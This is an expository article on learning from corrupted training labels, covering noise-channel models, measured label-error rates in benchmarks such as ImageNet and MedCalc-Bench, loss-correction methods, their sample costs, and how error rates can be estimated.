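# Learning from corrupted training labels: error-rate correction, crowd workers, adversaries and the limits of each

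## How do training labels get corrupted, and how is the corruption described?

Label noise means wrong labels in a machine learning system's training data. A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "cat" for a photograph, "spam" for an email or "malignant" for a scan. Statisticians took up the problem in the late 1970s, when Dawid and Skene modelled the error rates of individual annotators. Computer scientists followed in 1988, when Angluin and Laird worked out what a program can still learn if each label has a fixed probability of being reversed.

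Training labels are usually corrupted by ordinary mistakes and shortcuts. Annotators get tired or can't tell two species of snake apart. Dataset builders save money by having a program assign labels, for instance by labelling each image with the search term that retrieved it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) traced the wrong labels in seven language model benchmarks to mechanical labelling rules, errors copied from older datasets and questions with no single defensible answer. Occasionally, an adversary with access to the training data corrupts labels to make the finished system fail.

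### Training on recorded labels

A classifier is a function that takes an example's features (pixel values, word counts, test results) and returns a class. In supervised classification, a training program builds this function from examples whose labels someone has already recorded. To compare candidate functions the program needs a score for each answer, the loss. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the classifier's answer differs from the label and 0 when they match. The risk of a classifier $h$ is its expected loss $\ell$ on a fresh example $x$ with its correct label $y$:

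$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h(x), y)]$$

Nobody can compute the risk directly, because it is an average over every example the world might produce. Empirical risk minimisation instead picks the classifier with the smallest average loss on the available examples. Neural networks usually train on a smoother loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the recorded label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. A wrong label on an otherwise easy example can therefore have a large effect on training.

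The average loss of a fixed classifier approaches its risk as the number of correctly labeled examples grows. If some labels are wrong, the average loss instead approaches what *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) calls the disagreement rate, which is how often the classifier differs from the recorded label, whether or not that label is correct. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the disagreement rate but does not close the gap between that rate and the risk.

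### The noise channel

Call the true class of an example its clean label, and the class on record its noisy label. Engineers describe a bad telephone line as a channel that takes in one symbol and sometimes puts out another, and the same picture works for labels. A noise channel is the random process that turns a clean label into a noisy one. In the simplest cases a single table describes it completely. This is the transition matrix $T$, whose entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the chance that an example of true class $i$ goes on record as class $j$. Suppose that 30% of the positives in a medical dataset end up on record as negative, and 10% of the negatives as positive:

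| True class | On record as positive | On record as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Negative | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row sums to 1, because every example ends up on record as something.

How far one can trust a recorded label depends on how common the classes are as well as on this table. If 500 of 1,000 examples are positive, the channel produces 400 recorded positives, of which 50 (12.5%) are wrong. If only 100 are positive, the same channel produces 160 recorded positives, of which 90 (56%) are wrong. Names and notation vary between papers. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) writes $T$ with rows and columns swapped, and uses "confusion matrix" for the reverse probabilities, the chance of each true class given the recorded one. In crowdsourcing, "confusion matrix" usually means the transition matrix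 of one worker.

Many examples do not settle their own class. A blurry scan may be malignant with probability 0.8, given everything visible in it. The clean posterior $p(x)$ is the list of such probabilities, one for each true class, given the features $x$. The noisy posterior $\tilde p(x)$ is the same list for the recorded label. If the channel depends only on the true class, the two have a simple relation. An example can reach recorded class $j$ by way of any true class $i$, so one adds up the routes:

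$$\tilde p_j(x) = \sum_i T_{ij}\, p_i(x), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde p(x) = T^{\top} p(x)$$

For the blurry scan, the recorded label is positive with probability $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.58$. In general, if the clean label is positive with probability $p$, the recorded label is positive with probability $0.1 + 0.6p$.

With plenty of data, a flexible model trained on these labels learns the noisy posterior, $0.1 + 0.6p$, where $p$ is an example's true chance of being positive. It predicts "positive" when this exceeds 1/2, which requires $p$ to exceed 2/3, so it gets every example with $p$ between 1/2 and 2/3 wrong. If every example were clear-cut, with $p$ equal to 0 or 1, the noisy posterior would be 0.1 or 0.7 and the classifier would still be right. The harm from this channel therefore falls on the doubtful cases, at least when data is unlimited.

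### How much freedom the corrupter has

The mildest assumption is that every label flips with the same probability $\eta$, below one half, whatever the example. (With more than two classes, the usual version spreads the errors evenly over the wrong classes.) A classifier then disagrees with the record in two ways: it errs on an intact label, or it is right about a flipped one. As Diochnos shows, adding these up gives a disagreement rate of

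$$(1-\eta)R(h) + \eta(1-R(h)) = \eta + (1-2\eta)R(h)$$

A classifier with lower risk also disagrees less often with the noisy labels, so the noise doesn't change the ranking of classifiers, but it shrinks the differences between them. At $\eta = 0.2$, risks of 5% and 10% become disagreement rates of 23% and 26%, which take more data to tell apart. The sufficient sample size in Angluin and Laird's theorem grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, so it is 2.8 times as large at 20% noise as with clean labels, and 25 times as large at 40%.

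Class-conditional noise allows a different error rate for each true class, as in the medical table. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, defend the assumption with an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where annotators are more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player. For two classes, the usual condition is that the two error rates sum to less than 1. One rate may then exceed one half, and a recorded positive is still some evidence of a true positive. However, the learner loses the guarantee about ranking, as the shift of the cutoff from 1/2 to 2/3 showed.

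The assumption also requires that a sharp photograph of a tiger and a dim one be equally likely to be mislabeled, which is hard to believe. Instance-dependent noise drops this assumption and lets the error rates vary with the features. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard case, since an image's quality and difficulty affect the accuracy of its label. The formula for the noisy posterior still holds for each example, with a matrix $T(x)$ in place of $T$, but there is no longer a single matrix to estimate.

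The flip rates need some limit, because otherwise the labels could be worthless where they matter. Massart noise, the standard version for two classes, lets an adversary choose the flip rate of each example, provided that every rate stays under a fixed bound below one half. The labels are still flipped at random, independently of one another. Tsybakov noise lets rates approach one half, as long as examples with rates near one half are rare.

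In malicious classification noise, a more powerful adversary gets access to each example independently with a fixed probability, and then records whichever label it likes. This is not much worse than uniform flips, at least when some candidate classifier is perfect on clean data and the learner can find the candidate with the fewest disagreements. Diochnos gives the argument, which goes back to Sloan. The adversary starts from a dataset with uniform flips and restores some labels. Each restoration removes one disagreement from the true classifier and at most one from any rival, so the true classifier still has the fewest disagreements.

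An adversary may instead see the whole dataset and choose which labels to alter, up to a fixed number. Suppose it can change 500 labels out of 10,000. If the changes are scattered at random, they amount to 5% noise everywhere. If they are all made within one group of 900 similar examples, most of that group's labels are wrong, and a classifier that follows the majority in each group will misclassify all 900, or 9% of the dataset. No transition matrix describes this corruption, because the changes are not random draws that depend on a class or on an example's features. Diochnos calls it poisoning and reserves the word "noise" for corruption whose location the adversary does not choose, though older papers use the term "nasty classification noise". Applied papers use terms borrowed from the study of missing data, and these are not settled either. Feature-dependent noise is "noisy not at random"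 in Frénay and Verleysen's 2014 survey but "noisy at random" for Diochnos.

All of these kinds of corruption leave the inputs unchanged. Kearns and Li proved that if an adversary can replace whole examples, much less noise is enough to prevent accurate learning. Suppose two candidate rules agree everywhere except on one kind of example, which makes up 5% of the data. The adversary inserts an example of that kind with the wrong label at every opportunity. At a noise rate of 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, the false examples are as frequent as the genuine ones. The data then looks the same whichever rule is true, and no sample, however large, can guarantee an error below 5%. If the adversary can corrupt only the labels, learning can succeed at noise rates close to one half. Other attacks alter the input but keep its label correct, so a method that looks for wrong labels will not find any.

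### Several workers, several labels

In crowdsourcing, a dataset builder sends each item to a handful of workers over the internet and combines their answers into a single label. Some "workers" are programs. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 25,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, supplied some 14 million annotations for ImageNet. Paying everyone to label everything would cost too much, so each worker typically labels only a subset of the items, and the builder gets a large, mostly empty table of items against workers.

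In the model of Dawid and Skene, each worker is a noise channel with its own confusion matrix, and the workers err independently of one another given the true class. For a two-class task, a perfect worker has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). A careless worker who clicks at random has (0.5, 0.5) in both rows, and one who always answers "negative" has (0, 1) in both. In these two careless cases the rows are identical, so the answer doesn't depend on the true class. A hostile worker who reads each item and reverses the right answer has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Anyone who knows that this worker is hostile can reverse the answers and learn as much as from a perfect worker. Hostile workers who coordinate their answers are a worse problem, because they break the assumption of independent errors.

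*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which quality checks had already identified the spammers, workers who answer without doing the task. Spammers made up 19 of the 123 annotators of a harmful-language dataset (15%) and 40 of the 207 respondents to a survey of Mechanical Turk workers (19%). Most of them had answer patterns like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, whereas many filtering methods are designed to catch random clicking. Both tasks asked for opinions, so the shares may not carry over to tasks with a right answer. The team found no other available datasets that met its criteria and kept the spammers' responses.

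### How many labels are wrong

The best-studied case is the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag 5,440 images whose recorded label looked improbable given a trained model's predictions. They showed each image to five crowd workers and counted an error when fewer than three agreed with the recorded label. They found 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the set. Across ten well-known test sets, the same approach found an average error rate of 3.3%, from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for the doodles of QuickDraw. These figures are lower bounds, since nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag.

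For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven annotators trained in-house reviewed all 50,000 images with the help of model suggestions. They found about 12% of the original labels wrong, twice the earlier figure, though some of the increase may come from the team's revisions to class names and descriptions during the work. About 8% of the images show some ImageNet class but not the recorded one, and another 3.8% show no ImageNet class at all. A third of all images need more than one label. A transition matrix assumes exactly one true class per example, which many ImageNet images don't have.

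Label error rates can be higher where labelling takes expertise. MedCalc-Bench tests whether language models can compute medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 extracted the relevant values from the notes, and scripts calculated the reference answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) ran an AI auditor five times on each of the 1,047 test items, and it flagged 26.6% of them in at least four runs. Separate AI agents then recomputed the scores without seeing the original answers, which gave an estimate that at least 27.3% of items were wrong or unanswerable. The same model did both jobs, so the agreement between the two figures is weaker confirmation than it looks. Physicians provided a better check. On 50 of the most disputed items, their answers matched the recomputed answer 37 times and the original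 10 times.

Some of these mistakes were built into the procedure. One script counted a component of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice. That error will recur wherever the script runs, so independent random flips describe it poorly. The mistakes also affected training. Late in training, a small language model trained on the original answers averaged 38.4% on the physicians' 50 items, while a copy trained on the recomputed answers averaged 51.9%. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports an even higher error rate for translations of English into formal logic, with annotation errors in roughly 42% of the items that people checked in each of two datasets.

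Audits that rely on models alone probably undercount label errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared AI judges with the new ImageNet annotations on 5,464 pictures from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that classifiers tend to get wrong. Under the new annotations, 32% of the pictures had no correct label. The AI judges flagged only 17% as mislabelled and detected 40% of the real errors.

All these figures describe test or validation data. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives comparable figures for training data. In Food-101N, a set of food photographs labelled with their search queries, human checks found that 18.4% of the labels on 52,867 training images were wrong. CIFAR-10H is a set of small pictures with about 51 human answers each. When one answer per picture was kept at random for training, 5.1% of the labels were wrong.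 In CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which other researchers collected to study human error, the share of wrong labels ranges from 9% to 40%.

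## If the error rates are known, can their effect be undone?

Their effect can usually be undone with more data. Uniform flips need hardly any correction. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a customs official who must pick, from a finite list, the rule that tells smugglers from other travellers. With correct labels, any rule that fits enough past inspections will do. A single mislabelled traveller may leave no rule on the list that fits them all, so the official should pick the rule with the fewest disagreements. Uniform flips at a rate below one half don't change the ranking of rules, so a large enough sample will lead the official to a good one. The official doesn't need to know the flip rate $\eta$. The true rule disagrees with the recorded labels at rate $\eta$ on average, and no rule has a lower average rate, so the lowest disagreement rate on the list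 serves as an estimate of $\eta$.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which uncorrected label noise did little damage. A standard support vector machine (a classifier that fits a boundary between two classes) scored 90.8% on a small artificial dataset with clean labels, and 88.5% after the researchers flipped 40% of the training labels.

This good news has two limits. First, most programs train on a smooth loss instead of counting disagreements. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that even mild uniform noise can then leave a simple linear model little better than guessing. Second, counting disagreements also goes wrong when the error rates differ between classes, as the shift of the cutoff from 1/2 to 2/3 showed. Knowing the transition matrix $T$ lets us correct both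 problems.

### Correcting the loss

Take the medical channel again, which records 30% of positives as negative and 10% of negatives as positive. The training program sees only the recorded label, so it can charge one loss, $a$, when that label is positive and another, $b$, when it is negative. Natarajan and colleagues choose $a$ and $b$ so that the noise averages out. Write $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ for the losses that the model's prediction would incur on a true positive and a true negative. Then the requirement is

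$$0.7a + 0.3b = \ell_+, \qquad 0.1a + 0.9b = \ell_-$$

The coefficients are the rows of $T$. Two equations in two unknowns have a unique solution unless the rows are proportional, and here it is

$$a = 1.5\,\ell_+ - 0.5\,\ell_-, \qquad b = -0.17\,\ell_+ + 1.17\,\ell_-$$

With any number of classes, the list of corrected losses $\tilde\ell$ must satisfy $T\tilde\ell = \ell$, so $\tilde\ell = T^{-1}\ell$. Patrini and colleagues extended the method from two classes to many and call it backward correction, because multiplying by $T^{-1}$ reverses one step of the noise.

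Suppose the model predicts "positive" and the loss is 0-1. The clean losses are 0 for a true positive and 1 for a true negative. The corrected losses are $-0.5$ when the recorded label is positive and about 1.17 (exactly 7/6) when it is negative. On 1,000 examples of each class they add up as follows:

| True class | Recorded as positive | Recorded as negative | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
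| 1,000 positives | 700 × (−0.5) = −350 | 300 × 7/6 = 350 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 negatives | 100 × (−0.5) = −50 | 900 × 7/6 = 1,050 | 1,000 | 1 |

The model was right about every positive and wrong about every negative, and the averages match. The credit of 0.5 for each recorded positive offsets the 300 positives that the model appears to get wrong.

Because the averages are correct for each class separately, they are also correct for any mixture of classes, and so for any example, however uncertain its class. This is true for every model. The average corrected loss of a fixed classifier on noisy data therefore approaches its risk, whereas the uncorrected average would approach the disagreement rate. The method does not identify which labels are wrong.

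### Correcting the prediction

Forward correction keeps the same loss function but changes its input. The network outputs an estimate $q(x)$ of the clean posterior. The training program multiplies this by the channel to get $T^{\top}q(x)$, the implied probabilities of the recorded labels, and uses them to compute ordinary cross-entropy. If the network gives a scan a 0.8 chance of being malignant, the implied chance of a recorded positive is 0.58. The loss is then $-\ln 0.58 \approx 0.54$ if the recorded label is positive and $-\ln 0.42 \approx 0.87$ if it is negative. After training, the user drops the multiplication and uses $q(x)$ directly.

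Cross-entropy has the property that its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the actual ones. With unlimited noisy data and a flexible enough network, training therefore ends where the implied probabilities match the noisy posterior:

$$T^{\top}q(x) = \tilde p(x) = T^{\top}p(x)$$

If $T$ has an inverse, the only solution is $q(x) = p(x)$, the clean posterior. Training doesn't require computing the inverse, because minimising the loss has the same effect. But if both rows of $T$ were (0.5, 0.5), $T$ would have no inverse. Every $q(x)$ would then imply the same 50% chance of a recorded positive, and no amount of data could identify the right one (a later section covers what can still be learned from such channels).

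Patrini and colleagues point out that the guarantee for forward correction is weaker than the one for backward correction, because it covers only the best of all possible models. Backward correction gives every model its correct average loss, so it also ranks imperfect models correctly. With forward correction, a network too simple to represent the clean posterior may learn a different approximation from the one it would learn from clean labels.

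In exchange, the loss stays bounded. On the medical channel, the implied chance of a recorded positive always lies between 0.1 and 0.7, so the loss on a recorded positive lies between 0.36 and 2.3. One wrong label on an easy example therefore does less harm than under uncorrected cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. The network may still fit wrong labels, however, and *Label Noise* treats overfitting under forward correction as a separate problem, discussed later with the other problems of over-trained networks.

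### Moving the threshold

With two classes there is a cheaper option, which is to train on the noisy labels as they stand and correct the decision afterwards. On the medical channel the noisy posterior is $0.1 + 0.6p$, where $p$ is the clean chance of a positive. The right decision is "positive" when $p$ exceeds 1/2, and at that point the noisy posterior is 0.4. So the user moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. In general, if $\rho_+$ is the share of positives recorded as negative and $\rho_-$ the share of negatives recorded as positive, the threshold is

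$$\frac{1-\rho_+ + \rho_-}{2}$$

For uniform flips this is 1/2, which is why the support vector machine above needed no adjustment.

One can also build the shift into training by giving errors on recorded positives a weight of 0.6 and errors on recorded negatives a weight of 0.4. Natarajan and colleagues prove that this weighted disagreement rate equals $0.3R(h)$ plus a constant that is the same for every classifier $h$. The weighting thus restores the ranking of classifiers that unequal error rates had changed. Practitioners were already using weighted versions of support vector machines and logistic regression, and the theorem explains why they tolerate noise.

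Natarajan and colleagues tested both of their methods on six small benchmark datasets with 30% and 10% error rates. Backward-corrected logistic regression was more accurate than a weighted support vector machine on four datasets, including a heart disease dataset where the gap was 27 percentage points. The support vector machine was more accurate on the other two, by 12 points on thyroid data. These results are weak evidence about which correction is better, because the two methods start from different classifiers. The researchers also tuned the corrections on held-out noisy data instead of supplying the true rates.

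Moving the threshold corrects decisions but not probabilities. To recover $p$, the user has to compute $p = (\tilde p - 0.1)/0.6$. If the model estimates $\tilde p$ as 0.05, the result is $-0.08$, which is not a probability. Dividing by 0.6 also multiplies every error in the estimate by 1.67. This factor grows as the channel gets noisier, which also affects backward correction.

### What correction costs

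*A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) gives the most general treatment. It allows more kinds of recorded label than there are classes, so $T$ need not be square and may have no ordinary inverse. It instead requires the channel to have a left inverse, a matrix $R$ such that $R\,T^{\top}p = p$ for every $p$, which turns every noisy posterior back into the clean one. Such a matrix exists whenever no row of $T$ is a linear combination of the others. With two classes and two recorded labels, this fails only if the error rates sum to exactly 1, which makes the rows identical. A sum above 1 is not a problem when $T$ is known, because the user can reverse the labels, as with a known hostile worker.

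Missing labels are a simple case where $T$ isn't square. Suppose each label survives with probability 0.2 and is otherwise blank. Multiplying the loss by five on labelled examples and setting it to zero on blank ones gives the right average loss for both classes. This amounts to discarding the blanks, which van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) also suggest in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* as the obvious alternative to a more elaborate correction.

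Van Rooyen and Williamson measure how much the correction enlarges the loss by the ratio $r$ of the largest corrected loss, in absolute value, to the largest clean loss. In their guarantee for a learner that minimises the corrected loss, the error term is proportional to $r/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples, so it takes $r^2$ times as many noisy labels to get the same guarantee as with clean ones. On the medical channel, the largest corrected 0-1 loss is 1.5, for predicting "negative" on a recorded positive, so the guarantee requires 2.25 times as many labels.

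A buyer of labels can therefore multiply each supplier's price by $r^2$ and start with the supplier with the lowest result. If clean labels cost $1 each and labels from the medical channel cost 40 cents, the noisy labels are the better buy, since 0.40 × 2.25 is 0.90.

Van Rooyen and Williamson also derive a lower bound that applies to every method. It depends on the distance between the two most dissimilar rows of $T$, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. For the medical channel this distance is 0.6, and the bound treats $n$ noisy labels as worth at most $0.6n$ clean ones. These worst-case bounds therefore put the factor between 1.67 and 2.25. In the missing-label example the distance is 0.2, and discarding the blanks requires five times as many examples, which matches the bound.

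The cost rises steeply as the rows of $T$ approach each other. For uniform flips, the corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell_{\text{recorded}} - \eta\,\ell_{\text{opposite}}}{1-2\eta}$$

where $\ell_{\text{recorded}}$ is the loss computed on the recorded label and $\ell_{\text{opposite}}$ the loss computed on the other one. At 45% flips the weights are 5.5 and $-4.5$. A perfect classifier then has a corrected 0-1 loss of $-4.5$ on 55% of examples and 5.5 on the rest. These average to zero, but the variance is $\eta(1-\eta)/(1-2\eta)^2$, or about 25. The last column below shows what that means for someone who only wants to measure the risk of this perfect classifier with a standard error of one percentage point.

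| Flip rate | Weight on recorded label | Weight on opposite label | Noisy labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1,400 |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 4,400 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 60,000 |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 250,000 |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 | 6.2 million |

With many classes, two similar rows of $T$ are enough to cause this problem, even if all the other classes have clean labels. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing $T$ with the identity matrix (the matrix of a noiseless channel) before inverting it. With a flip rate of 45%, an equal mixture gives the matrix for a flip rate of 22.5%, and the weights shrink to 1.41 and $-0.41$. This reduces the variance, but the correction now removes only part of the bias.

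Negative losses cause a further difficulty during training. Let $t$ be the network's raw score in favour of the recorded label. The two-class cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-t})$ on the recorded label, and on the opposite label it is larger by exactly $t$. At 45% flips the corrected loss is therefore

$$5.5\ln(1+e^{-t}) - 4.5\left[\ln(1+e^{-t}) + t\right] = \ln(1+e^{-t}) - 4.5t$$

The correction only adds a straight line. For a linear model this is good news, because the curvature of the loss doesn't change and a loss with a single valley keeps it. (Natarajan and colleagues prove this for a family of losses that includes the squared loss but not the hinge loss of support vector machines.)

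But the corrected loss on an example has no lower bound. Ordinary cross-entropy flattens out near zero once the network is confident of the recorded label, so its gradient fades. The slope of the corrected loss never falls below 4.5 in magnitude, so the loss keeps falling as the network grows more confident. With unlimited data, similar examples with the opposite recorded label would pull the score back. A flexible network with a finite dataset can instead fit each example separately, wrong labels included, and its average loss will keep falling. The individual training steps are also erratic. When the network is undecided, with $t = 0$, each label pushes the score ten times as hard as it would without correction, and almost half of the pushes are in the wrong direction.

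Forward correction has neither the negative losses nor the large weights, and the experiments of Patrini and colleagues favour it. They corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, by moving labels between similar classes, such as from truck to automobile. They then gave the training program the true $T$. The table shows accuracy on clean test labels, in percent:

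| Dataset and share of labels moved in affected classes | No correction | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 89.0 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 63.5 | 53.8 | 68.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 |

The same networks reached 90.1% and 68.5% on clean labels without correction, so forward correction undid nearly all the damage, even where most labels in the affected classes were wrong. Backward correction helped at the high noise rate but hurt at the low one. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point mean little.

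This is close to the ideal case, since the noise did follow the matrix. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels, Patrini and colleagues estimated $T$ from images that also had curated labels. Accuracy rose from 68.9% without correction to 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction. Training on 50,000 clean labels alone gave 75.2%. The small gain from correction does not contradict the theorems, because real labelling errors may not follow a single matrix and the estimate of $T$ may have been off. But the results suggest that anyone who can get clean labels should train on them as well as use them to estimate $T$.

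### When there is enough data but not enough time

The results so far concern how many examples are needed. Computing time is a separate constraint, and knowing the noise rate does not always help with it. Angluin and Laird's method has to find the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, and the list of possible rules may be enormous. Angluin and Laird proved that this search is NP-complete even for rules as simple as "all of these features are present", which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. But their proof rules out only this strategy. For the same rules, and for a much wider family, they gave a fast algorithm that tests each condition separately against the noisy data and keeps those that pass.

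Nobody has found such a workaround for parity functions. Each example is a string of $n$ bits, and a secret subset of the positions determines the label, which is 1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Without noise, the problem is easy because each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Adding equations together to cancel unknowns (Gaussian elimination) then finds the subset after about $n$ examples.

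Noise ruins this method, because adding equations also adds their errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that the sum of $s$ noisy labels is correct with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2\eta)^s$$

At 25% noise, a sum of two labels is right 62.5% of the time and a sum of ten only 50.05% of the time. Elimination may add up as many as $n$ labels, and the result is then practically a random guess.

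The data nevertheless contains enough information to identify the true parity function. If the bits are random, the true function disagrees with 25% of the labels and every other parity function with 50%, so a number of examples proportional to $n$ is enough to tell them apart. But trying every candidate takes $2^n$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 bits. A search also can't get gradually closer, since a guess that is wrong about a single position disagrees just as often as any other wrong guess. Backward correction would turn the 25% and 50% into the true risks, 0% and 50%, but all wrong guesses would still have the same risk, so the search would be no easier.

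Most noise-tolerant algorithms, including those that minimise an average corrected loss, use the data only through averages over examples. As Blum and colleagues recount, any efficient algorithm of this kind can be made to tolerate uniform noise, but none can learn parity functions efficiently. Their own method instead groups examples that agree on a block of bits, adds pairs within each group so that the block cancels, then repeats this on the next block. It can isolate one position by adding roughly $\sqrt{n}/2$ examples instead of up to $n$, so a faint signal survives the noise. The method needs $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ examples and a running time of the same order, which is only slightly faster than trying every parity function.

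Researchers conjecture that noisy parity is hard, but no one has proved it. In August 2026, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still assumed it for any fixed noise rate between 0 and one half. Such beliefs are sometimes wrong. In November 2026, NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) described an unexpected attack on lattice-based encryption, a different problem that researchers had also thought intractable.

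## Can the error rates be learned from one noisy label per example?

The error rates can't be learned from one noisy label per example without a further assumption. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives a two-class example. Suppose 70% of examples of a certain kind are labeled positive. They may all be truly positive, with 30% of their labels flipped. Or each may be positive with probability 0.7, with labels flipped for 10% of positives and 23.3% of negatives, which also gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3 = 0.70. More data would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

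A large dataset narrows the possible error rates but does not determine them, even though the same matrix $T$ has to fit every example. A channel that flips a share $\rho_+$ of positives and $\rho_-$ of negatives can only produce noisy posteriors between $\rho_-$ and $1-\rho_+$. On the medical channel the noisy posterior is $0.1 + 0.6p$, so it ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 if the data includes clear-cut cases of both classes. That range rules out any $\rho_-$ above 10% and any $\rho_+$ above 30%, but every pair of rates up to those limits fits perfectly. Even zero noise fits, if the true probability of a positive is between 10% and 70% for every scan.

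With any number of classes, the trouble is that a matrix can be a product of two others. If $T = UV$, then

$$\tilde p(x) = T^{\top}p(x) = V^{\top}\left(U^{\top}p(x)\right)$$

so the channel $V$ with clean posterior $U^{\top}p(x)$ explains the data as well as the truth does. Forward correction with an adjustable $T$ can therefore fit the noisy labels perfectly and still end up with the wrong matrix. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, point out that one wrong answer is always available, namely that there is no noise and the noisy posterior is the clean one.

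Each estimator below adds an assumption that narrows the possible error rates to one set. All of them also assume that one matrix of error rates holds for the whole dataset and that labels are right more often than wrong, though papers define this slightly differently. Without the second of these assumptions, swapping the class names would fit the data equally well. Several labels per example, or the labels of similar examples, can also narrow the rates to one set, and the next section covers both.

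### Choosing the noisiest channel that fits

In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) tried to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays in a radiation detector. They had no clean sample of either particle, because nuclear material emits both and background radiation contaminates even a pure gamma-ray source. Their solution is to choose the noisiest channel compatible with the data. On the medical channel, this gives the correct rates of 30% and 10%.

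The choice is correct if the classes are mutually irreducible, meaning that neither class's distribution of features is a mixture containing some of the other's. Equivalently, the clean posterior must get arbitrarily close to 0 for some examples and to 1 for others. Two normal distributions with the same variance and different means satisfy this, although the posterior never reaches 0 or 1. If one distribution is wider than the other, the condition fails, because the probability that an example came from the narrower one never gets arbitrarily close to 1.

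To compute the rates, Blanchard and colleagues use mixture proportion estimation, which finds the largest share of one distribution that another could contain. Take the 500 positives and 500 negatives from the first section, which the channel turns into 400 recorded positives and 600 recorded negatives. A group of 100 certain negatives supplies 10 of the recorded positives (2.5%) and 90 of the recorded negatives (15%). The ratio of these shares is 1/6, and no group has a lower one. The program searches for this minimum, and then for the corresponding minimum in the other direction. That is 2/7, from a group of certain positives. With $a = 1/6$ and $b = 2/7$, the shares of wrong labels are

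$$\frac{a(1-b)}{1-ab} = \frac18 \text{ of recorded positives}, \qquad \frac{b(1-a)}{1-ab} = \frac14 \text{ of recorded negatives}$$

That makes 50 and 150 wrong labels, or flip rates of 10% and 30%. Liu and colleagues proved that for two classes, knowing these proportions is equivalent to knowing $T$, but they found no easy extension to more classes.

If irreducibility is false, the method overestimates the noise. Suppose that no scan is more than 40% likely to be malignant and that the highest noisy posterior is therefore 0.34. The method then estimates that 66% of positives are flipped. In general, it puts the decision threshold at the midpoint of the observed range. Here that is a clean posterior of 0.2, so the method calls many scans malignant when it should call none. When the clean posterior runs from 0.05 to 0.9, the harm is slight because the midpoint, 0.475, is close to the correct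 threshold of 0.5. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) notes that with a finite number of distinct examples, irreducibility fails whenever each of them could belong to either class. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) reports that it fails in several applications and offers a correction that works under a weaker condition.

Blanchard and colleagues show that any rule for choosing a solution other than assuming irreducibility must fail on some pairs of recorded distributions, treat the two classes differently, change its solution abruptly when the noise changes slightly, or give a different answer for the clean classes when someone adds a little noise to them. This is a good argument for irreducibility as a default, but it isn't evidence that a given dataset satisfies it.

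### Reading the matrix off anchor points

An anchor point is an example that belongs to one class with certainty. Its noisy posterior is that class's row of $T$, since no other class contributes. A scan that is certainly malignant is labeled positive with probability 0.7 and negative with probability 0.3, which is the first row of the medical matrix.

Patrini and colleagues used this to estimate $T$ for any number of classes. They trained an ordinary network on the noisy labels, took for each class the example with the highest predicted probability of that class, and copied the network's predictions for it into $T$. (They also suggested using the 97th percentile instead of the maximum, as a guard against outliers.)

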